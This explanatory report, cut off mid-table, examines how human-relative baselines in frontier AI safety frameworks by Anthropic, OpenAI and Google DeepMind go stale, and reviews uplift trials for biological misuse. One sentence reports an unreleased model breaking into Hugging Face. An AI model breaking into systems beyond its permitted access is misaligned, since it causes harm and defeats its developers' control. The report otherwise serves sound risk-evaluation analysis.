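# How human-relative baselines in AI risk thresholds go stale as capabilities rise

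## How AI risk thresholds are measured against people

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable of the day, and the policies deal only with the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers began writing these policies voluntarily in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish similar policies.

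Every policy that sets AI risk thresholds needs a reference point, or baseline, because danger has no natural unit. Very often the baseline is human-relative, meaning that it is a group of people, such as science graduates with no experience of the task, a few leading specialists, or a company's own research staff. A properly stated human-relative baseline specifies what those people can do, with which tools, and in how much time.

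### The if-then structure

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) described the problem as writing rules for risks that did not yet exist but could arrive quickly. The policy addressed this with conditional, or if-then, commitments, which require the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

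The "if" is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability. An evaluation provides evidence on whether a model has reached it. The "then" is usually a package of safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use them. To find out whether its models can do that, the company tests their biological knowledge, and it has also supported a long laboratory trial. In May 2025 it activated a package called AI Safety Level 3 for the relevant models. The package includes classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

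Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and deliberately left level 4 and above mostly blank. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

OpenAI uses two thresholds for each risk. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The equivalent in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the Critical Capability Level. To set one, Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow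 one of those paths.

### Why people became the yardstick

In 2023 the drafters were planning for models that nobody had built. Large language models were then, as Anthropic puts it, "essentially chat interfaces", and OpenAI says it published its first framework well before models approached the capabilities described in it. A chat interface cannot release a pathogen without a person, so the drafters based their threat models (accounts of who might cause harm, and how) on a human attacker and what that attacker lacked.

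People who wanted biological weapons mostly lacked the know-how, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing new ones. The argument is roughly that very few people have the skill to cause a catastrophe, very few of those want to, and this rarity protects everyone else. A model that gives the skill to anyone who asks removes that protection. Comparing the model with people of different skill levels was therefore a way to estimate how much of the barrier remained.

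Comparing models with people was also practical. Companies had no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but they could recruit students for a trial or hire biologists to grade answers. The comparison could also still distinguish models from people, because models were weaker than the experts and could not act like the attackers. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

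OpenAI uses this comparison to decide which risks to track. One of its five criteria is that a risk be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI (OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example). This criterion tests marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, rather than the total risk in the world after the model's release.

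### Four kinds of human anchor

The human comparisons in the frameworks, and in the tests behind them, come in four types.

The most familiar kind of threshold measures how much a model helps a novice. A trial compares novices who have the model with a control group of similar novices who have only other tools, and the gain in success is called uplift. Anthropic's novices are people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI asks for a basic *relevant* technical background, which is narrower. A civil engineer would count for Anthropic and perhaps not for OpenAI. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources and does not mention training. The three thresholds seem similar but describe different populations, so a trial that shows whether a model meets one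 of them may not show whether it meets the others.

An expert-parity threshold compares the model itself with a person, usually someone with professional experience in the task. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" a team would otherwise have to recruit. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology is to enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, which is uplift for a skilled user rather than parity. An examiner can test for parity by giving the model the expert's job, but testing for uplift requires human participants.

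Some comparisons use equivalent human working time. The common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human hours, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Working hours are more common in evaluations and forecasts than in companies' rules. In the three companies' current frameworks, the thresholds for biology, cyber attacks and AI research contain no figure in hours. OpenAI comes closest, with a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement under which a new generation of model arrives in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024. But that is calendar time for a whole research effort, and it counts as a comparison with people only because they were doing most of the research in 2024.

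The most demanding comparison is whether a model can replace staff. Google's highest threshold for AI research is a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic has a similar test for its whole research staff. OpenAI's High threshold in the same area is less demanding. A model meets it if its effect equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

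Novices and experts appear mainly in thresholds about misuse, where the worry is what a malicious person could do. Working time and staff replacement appear mainly in thresholds about models that work on their own. Some thresholds in the frameworks don't refer to people. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks refers to automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and Google states its misuse thresholds in terms of additional expected harm.

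### The rule and the evidence for it

A threshold is a decision rule that sets what a company must do if a model meets a certain condition, but not how to determine whether the model meets it. Evaluations provide evidence of whether it does, and they can be good or bad independently of the rule.

Under OpenAI's procedure, a model that beats the pass mark on a test has not automatically reached the High threshold. The company runs automated tests on every covered model and sets the pass marks, which it calls "indicative thresholds", in advance. If the results are unclear or need checking, it can order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then uses its judgement to weigh all the evidence and recommend whether to treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI's leadership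 makes the final decision.

Deciding whether a model has crossed OpenAI's biology threshold, which concerns novices creating a known biological or chemical threat, takes a good deal of judgement. The evaluations OpenAI describes cover the information someone would need at five stages, from the idea to the release of an agent, including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. Even perfect answers would not show whether a novice can use them at a laboratory bench. The tests can also underestimate a model. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities after release.

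Google handles the uncertainty with a buffer. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to be triggered early, when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible when alerts come too early, but it means that Google both decides how serious an alert is and can change the threshold that triggered it.

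Anthropic has been the most open about how poorly this can work. It reported that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests alone were not strong evidence that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results came in.

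Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra, a model then in development, after concluding that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. In practice, the rule has shifted from applying safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability towards applying them when developers cannot show that it lacks one. This safer rule depends heavily on tests that models still fail, and by Anthropic's description, few quick tests of that kind remain in biology.

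### The frameworks in force in December 2026

| Company | Framework | Earlier versions | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026) | 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (December 2023) | 2 (April 15, 2025) |
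| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 17, 2026) |

Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, still links to version 3.4 as the current one. The major change came with version 3.0 in February, which revised what should happen when a model reaches a threshold more than it revised the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because a careful developer who pauses while others carry on may leave the world less safe. For each threshold,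 the recommendations now ask developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control, where the old policy set a fixed safety level. Evidence therefore matters more than it did under the old design, and human comparisons are a large part of that evidence.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. It said it was broadening its approach because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described this as a rewrite of a text that mostly dates from 2023. That description understates the changes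 in version 2, in which OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, introduced its five criteria for tracking a risk and stopped tracking persuasion.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but the new text did not come in time for Astra, the model that prompted it. *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity on September 1, under the existing framework. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices. It published an account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November, but appears to have issued no replacement framework by early December, which leaves version 2 in force. In a separate document from May 2026 that matches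 its practices to Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind listed that version as its latest in late July, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in the autumn, still assesses the model against both tracked and critical levels. In September, the trade report *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) presented the tracked levels and a stricter security standard as news. Both are already in the April text, so the report is probably a late account of version 3.1 rather than evidence of a newer version.

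Other large developers have similar policies. Meta's policy includes conditions for halting development, and OpenAI drew on it for the five criteria in version 2. Microsoft's also has halting conditions, as well as provisions for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. Amazon's covers how to test models and how often, but METR does not list it among the policies with conditions for halting development.

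## What it means for a human baseline to go stale

A human baseline is stale when comparing a model with it no longer tracks the risk the baseline was chosen to indicate, even if the measurement is accurate. For example, a company may correctly find that its new model answers biology questions better than most biologists, but learn very little about whether the model makes an attack more likely.

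A company that uses a human-relative threshold infers that a model below the human mark poses little enough risk to go without extra safeguards, and that a model that reaches the mark needs them. A stale baseline can still support one of these inferences but not the other, so the direction of the error matters. The threshold may trigger too early, before the danger justifies the safeguards, or too late, after the danger has arrived. It may also never trigger, because the test result stops changing while the risk keeps rising. Safeguards against biological misuse also turn away legitimate scientists, so triggering early does some harm, but triggering late is much worse for harms on the scale that these policies address.

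Baselines go stale in at least five ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### Models pass the people

Human scores are most useful while models are still below them. METR (2026), drawing lessons from a laboratory trial of AI assistance, notes that until recently companies could help rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. They can't do this once models do better than the experts. A model slightly better than the experts and one vastly better both count as "above expert", and they often get nearly the same score because there are few questions left to get right.

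Evaluators call this saturation, and it happened quickly in cybersecurity. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated".

When a model saturates a company's tests, the company has to judge the model on other grounds. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR found in a review.

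Saturation is rarely complete, though. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a set of hard ones still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. So the scores can still be informative after "better than an expert" no longer is.

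A threshold set at expert scores is therefore triggered once, when models first outscore the experts. That may be too early, because a score proves little, and the threshold won't be triggered again however much more capable later models are.

### The comparison group starts using AI

To measure what a model adds, researchers need people who work without it, and such people are getting harder to find. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment in August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) concluded that it could not trust the result. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50%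 of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

In the second experiment, developers who had returned from the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the experiment are those AI helps most. If a company used such a figure to judge how much AI accelerates its research, it would recognize too late that it had crossed its threshold.

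The same thing happens when the comparison group already has AI. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of novices complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 20% with last year's model and 25% with this year's. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the search engine but only five over last year's model, although the same share of novices succeed with it either way. If the baseline moves up with every release, each increase can look small and the threshold may never be reached.

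Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) deals with this by fixing a date. For novel weapons, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That keeps the baseline from changing, but METR's difficulties suggest that fewer and fewer skilled workers can stand in for that world. Novices in a supervised laboratory are easier to keep away from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI on the control group's laptops and network for eight weeks, and only 4 of its 76 members reported occasionally using AI to help them study.

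### Expert answers without an expert's hands

A virologist who can explain why an experiment failed has usually spent years doing experiments, so a written troubleshooting test also roughly measures a person's practical skill. A model can learn to give the same answers from text without being able to do the experiments or talk a beginner through them.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how wide that gap can be. The 153 novices worked on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use leading models from mid-2025, when such models were already beating experts on written biology tests. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not exclude a sizeable effect in either direction, but it gives no sign that expert-level answers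 turned novices into experts. A threshold based on written scores would have been triggered too early for these models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire only by doing, explains at most part of the result. The paper looked at the step in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the correct fragments, but only 12 of the 56 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that poor bench work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for other fragments too, and according to their notebooks, just 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. The 12 successes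 are 41% of the 29, though this may overstate how well the others would have done with the right fragments and method, since people who chose well may also have been better at bench work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The gap between answering questions and doing the lab work can therefore shrink even if novices' own lab skills don't improve. A company that learned in 2025 to discount written scores could act too late if it keeps doing so. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard in any case, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

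### A person's skill at a machine's volume

Suppose that an expert attempts a certain kind of attack once a year and succeeds in 30% of attempts. A model also succeeds in 30% of attempts, but makes a hundred of them a year. A test of skill finds the two equal. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

- for the expert, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- for the model, 0.3 × 100 = 30.

A parity threshold is reached when the model's success rate equals the expert's 30%. But if the expert makes one attempt a year and the model makes a hundred, the model matches the expert's yearly total with a success rate of only 0.3%. At 5%, still far below expert level on any test of skill, it produces five successes a year, nearly 17 times as many as the expert. The threshold is therefore reached too late, and the delay grows with the number of attempts the model can make.

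The example assumes that attempts can multiply by a hundred. This is plausible for attacks on software but much less so for a pathogen, because someone has to obtain materials and do the bench work every time. The example also doesn't specify whether the attempts fail independently. Copies of one model share blind spots, so they may tend to fail together. The expected number of successes is 30 either way, but at least one success is practically certain if the attempts are independent, while there is a 70% chance of none if they all succeed or fail together.

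There are early signs that AI adds both speed and volume. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can find and exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of experts, so it does more than replace skilled attackers. Even in biology, the limits of lab work do not apply to design work. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, expert users can have AI agents test and revise far more designs than before.

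Where thresholds mention cost, they mostly use it to decide whether a model counts as a substitute at all. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its research staff "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. A model that costs four times as much as the staff meets that condition, and so does one that costs a hundredth as much, although the second could do far more research on the same budget. Axios describes a need for cybersecurity tests that measure the effort or cost of an attack as well as how sophisticated an attack a model can carry out.

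### Far above people at some parts of a job, below them at others

The idea of a single "human level" fits people better than it fits models. Someone who does one part of a professional job well can usually do the other parts to a similar standard, so a single point on a single scale roughly describes their ability. Models are less even, and their weaknesses are not always where one would expect. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but did badly at choosing DNA fragments, a purely computational step where Rodriguez and colleagues had expected them to be particularly useful.

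When a model's abilities are uneven, whether it counts as "human level" depends on how its results on different parts of a job are combined. In a hypothetical job with four stages, all of which must succeed, an expert who succeeds at each stage 70% of the time completes the job 24% of the time (0.7⁴). A model that succeeds at three stages 99% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time averages 77% across the stages, higher than the expert's 70%, but it completes the job less than 10% of the time. If a human partner does the weak stage as well as the expert would, the model and partner together complete the job 68% of the time, nearly three times as often as the expert alone.

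A threshold is met too early if a model only has to match people at one part of a job. If the model has to do the whole job, the threshold is met too late and perhaps never, because people can cover for a model's persistent weakness while its strengths are already having an effect. A test of whether a model can replace an entire research staff runs this second risk. Anthropic partly guards against it with an alternative condition, based on the pace of AI progress, that does not require full replacement.

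### The argument against "human level" as a marker of danger

Behind these separate failures is a general argument that "human level" was only ever a proxy, and that the proxy gets worse as models approach it. It goes roughly like this:

1. What matters for safety is whether a model can do specific things, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a well-defended network or greatly speed up AI research.
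2. Each of these requires its own set of skills. Much of what people can do is irrelevant to it, and a model may succeed by another route. Chess programs probably still judged positions less well than grandmasters when they began to beat them, but they could search far more moves.
3. As long as models are worse than people at nearly everything useful, the distinction hardly matters. They lack all of the dangerous capabilities, and "below human level" is a safe summary.
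4. Skills improve at different rates. When a model first matches people at everything a task requires, it will already be far ahead of them at some of it, and may still be behind at many things the task does not require.
5. Near human level, then, the dangerous capabilities arrive at different times, some of them well before a model matches people overall. The label is least informative just when companies have to decide something.

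Few people would dispute that specific capabilities matter more than the label "human level." Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, objecting that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as the threat landscape, that also determine the risk. On that view, "human level" is a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

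How much this argument matters depends on how far apart the dangerous capabilities arrive. If they all came within a few months, a company that had prepared for "human level" would be ready for all of them, and the argument would be correct but unimportant. If they arrive years apart, a company that waits for AI to match humans in general will miss the early ones. Nobody knows the spacing in advance, which is a reason to watch for each capability separately.

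Developers can at least sometimes judge whether a model meets a risk threshold without comparing it to a human. OpenAI explains that a model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could decide that its model Astra met this description without settling whether Astra was as good as a professional hacker.

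### The case for keeping people in the comparison

One defence of human baselines is that decision-makers understand them. A minister can picture a science graduate with no laboratory experience far more easily than a score on an abstract scale. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to compare models with people, calls human baselines vital for policymakers who have to interpret AI evaluations.

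Experience with the frameworks weakens this defence, because a threshold that is easy to picture can still be very hard to check. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would help create agreement about AI risks, so that when a model crossed one, other companies and governments would also act. Anthropic says this mostly did not happen. It was unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, so it had only a weak case to make to others.

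A better defence is that people are part of the risk. In many threat models the attacker is a person with limited skill, so a company needs to know how much a model helps that person. People also supervise AI, and how far they can check a model's work depends on how far its abilities exceed theirs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each step up.

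This reply works where a person helps cause the outcome, such as an attacker who receives help or an overseer who might miss something. It does little for thresholds that use human performance only as a unit of measurement, as when a company asks whether a model scores like an expert because it has no better unit. Even where people belong in the comparison, someone has to keep the description of them up to date, because attackers and overseers now use AI too.

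### Stale or badly set

A threshold is stale if it once tracked the risk but stopped doing so when conditions changed. If it would not have worked even for the models and attackers that existed when it was written, it was badly set from the start.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) criticise thresholds set at human expert level in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* because they leave no margin of safety. They propose setting thresholds well below that level, for instance halfway to it, especially for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because the developer cannot take published weights back. This objection would hold even if models had stopped improving in 2025, so it concerns a threshold that was badly set rather than one that has gone stale. The same is true of Wei and colleagues' complaint that existing human baselines are not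 rigorous enough for a meaningful comparison.

Ignoring the number of attempts, by contrast, was reasonable in 2023, when attempts were still limited by how many people were willing to make them. Agents that act on their own remove that limit, so a parity threshold goes stale even if its wording stays the same.

Written biology tests could never prove that a model was dangerous. They have gone stale because they can no longer help show that a model is *not* dangerous, as they could when models did worse than experts.

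The remedies also differ. A company can fix a badly set threshold by moving it, but that won't fix a saturated test. If every new model scores above 95%, no pass mark will separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

A human baseline can stay useful after the AI result measured against it becomes outdated. Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, so its finding about AI was out of date almost at once. But METR notes that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do in a laboratory, and that the trial gave them a baseline. Researchers who gave newer models to similar novices, with the same tasks, could still compare the results with the 6.6% of novices who succeeded using the internet alone.

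## Uplift trials: people with AI against people without it

The laboratory study that produced the 6.6% figure is an uplift trial, the most direct test of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers recruit people of a stated skill level and randomly assign them to use the model or join a control group, which usually has a search engine. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the researchers report how much better the group with the model did. Random assignment should roughly balance talent and prior knowledge between the groups, so a large difference is probably due to the model.

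Researchers cannot let participants build a weapon, so they assign either a written plan or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. They often remove the model's safeguards too, because a company wants to know how much its model could help someone who got around them.

### Ratios and percentage points

Researchers can report a gain as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice can change which of two gains looks larger. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 8% on one task and from 40% to 60% on another. The first gain is larger as a ratio (4 versus 1.5), but the second is larger as a difference (20 percentage points versus 6). If 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds 60 successes on the first and 200 on the second.

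The ratio also can't exceed 1 divided by the control group's success rate, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. If the control group succeeds 2% of the time, a model reaches a fivefold threshold when people using it succeed 10% of the time. If the control group succeeds 15% of the time, people using the model have to succeed 75% of the time. Once the control group passes 20%, no model can reach the threshold. A threshold fixed as a ratio therefore gets harder to reach as people without the model become more capable, even though their greater capability doesn't make the model safer.

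A threshold fixed in percentage points has the opposite weakness. A rise from 1% to 8% would not trigger a rule that requires a ten-point gain, but an eightfold increase in successful attacks could be disastrous if each attack is severe enough.

Some papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 40% of people succeed without AI and 60% succeed with it, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5, an odds ratio of 2.25. Reading this as "2.25 times as likely" overestimates the effect, because people with AI are only 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

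### The first trials

RAND, an American research institute, published one of the first controlled trials in 2024, using models from the summer of 2023. It assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about 64% of the time.

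OpenAI's study of GPT-4, also from 2024, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university course in biology. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were reassuring about the models of the time, but they were too small to exclude a moderate effect.

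### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published the longest series of results, in the system cards (safety reports) that accompany its models. For the Claude 4 models of May 2025, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.70 times the control average), and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). Every plan still contained at least one critical failure.

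Anthropic had decided that a ratio of at least 5, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would be acceptable. But the control group scored 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4, below the threshold of 5. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the average scores, it would have been 0.75, also below its threshold.

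The lower mark of 2.8 was attainable, since it required a score of 70%. Opus 4 stayed below it, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the threshold and applied the stricter safeguards. The decision was sensible, but it rested more on judgement than on the numbers. Anthropic reported each of the two averages as accurate to within 13 points. Pairing the extremes gives ratios from 1.3 (50% over 38%) to 6.3 (76% over 12%). This range exaggerates the uncertainty, since both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once, but the groups were clearly too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8.

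In a second series of trials, experts with PhD-level training write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. These trials are relevant to Anthropic's higher threshold, which at the time concerned help for state weapons programmes. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. It had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign.

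Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the mark and seems only slightly more helpful than Opus 4. The difference looks much bigger in percentage points. Dividing the scores by the ratios gives control-group scores of about 27% in the Opus 4 trial and 34% in the Opus 4.5 trial, so the gain grew from about 22 points to about 33. The second control group probably did better because it had four days for the task instead of two. Anthropic was right to compare each group with a control group that had the same amount of time. But the ratio then depends on the time limit as well as on the model, and Opus 4.5 missed the mark by only 0.03.

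The trial had a second warning mark, based on critical failures, meaning errors that would probably make a protocol unworkable. The mark was originally an average below 4.5, out of a possible 18, among participants with the model. Anthropic lowered it to 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, explaining that the new figure better represents the obstacles to carrying out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. Participants with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, participants with that model averaged 4.3, which would have met the old mark but not the new one.

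Anthropic's reason for the change is plausible, because a protocol with four fatal errors is not much use. The company had also warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might revise the threshold. Still, registering a threshold in advance is meant to stop a company from adjusting it as its models get close.

The scores are also noisy. People with Opus 4.6 scored 52%, lower than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had a day less. Anthropic reported the Opus 4.5 score as 67% in the earlier card and 61% in the later one.

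Another trial tested whether the model could help 20 molecular biologists with doctorates work like world-class ones. They had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, and Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5. This time Anthropic had required both a significant difference and complete success by at least some participants, and none succeeded completely. That is a better rule than a ratio alone, because doubling a very low score can still leave people unable to do the task.

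Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Three larger trials appeared in 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models from mid-2025 or earlier got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those without. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval beside that figure is for an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two rates is about 3.4.

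Experts without AI had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. However, only ten people did the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so a model's ability to find the right source no longer helped.

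Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The novices were getting much less out of the models than they could have, so measured uplift could rise without any new model if users learn to defer to models more or ask better questions.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models of about the same age and, as described earlier, found that slightly fewer people completed the core steps with AI than without it. The people with AI did better on other measures. Of those, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they finished about six days sooner. More people with AI also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

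Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that the models help modestly, or possibly not at all. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who had the models lost confidence in them over the eight weeks.

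The largest of the three trials comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write attack plans in four fields, and about 140 of them worked on biology. One group planned without the model, another with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. A gain counted as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale in both comparisons.

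Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer met the standard. In biology the model gave no material uplift, even though experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19% of the plans made with it. As in the laboratory trial, good instruction did not reliably produce better results.

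The table lists the main biology results. The figures for Hong and colleagues are shares of people who succeeded, and the others are average scores.

| Trial | Task and participants | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written plan, novices | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written protocol, experts | about 27% | 50% | 1.8 | 22 |
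| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Written protocol, experts | about 34% | 67% | 2.0 | 33 |
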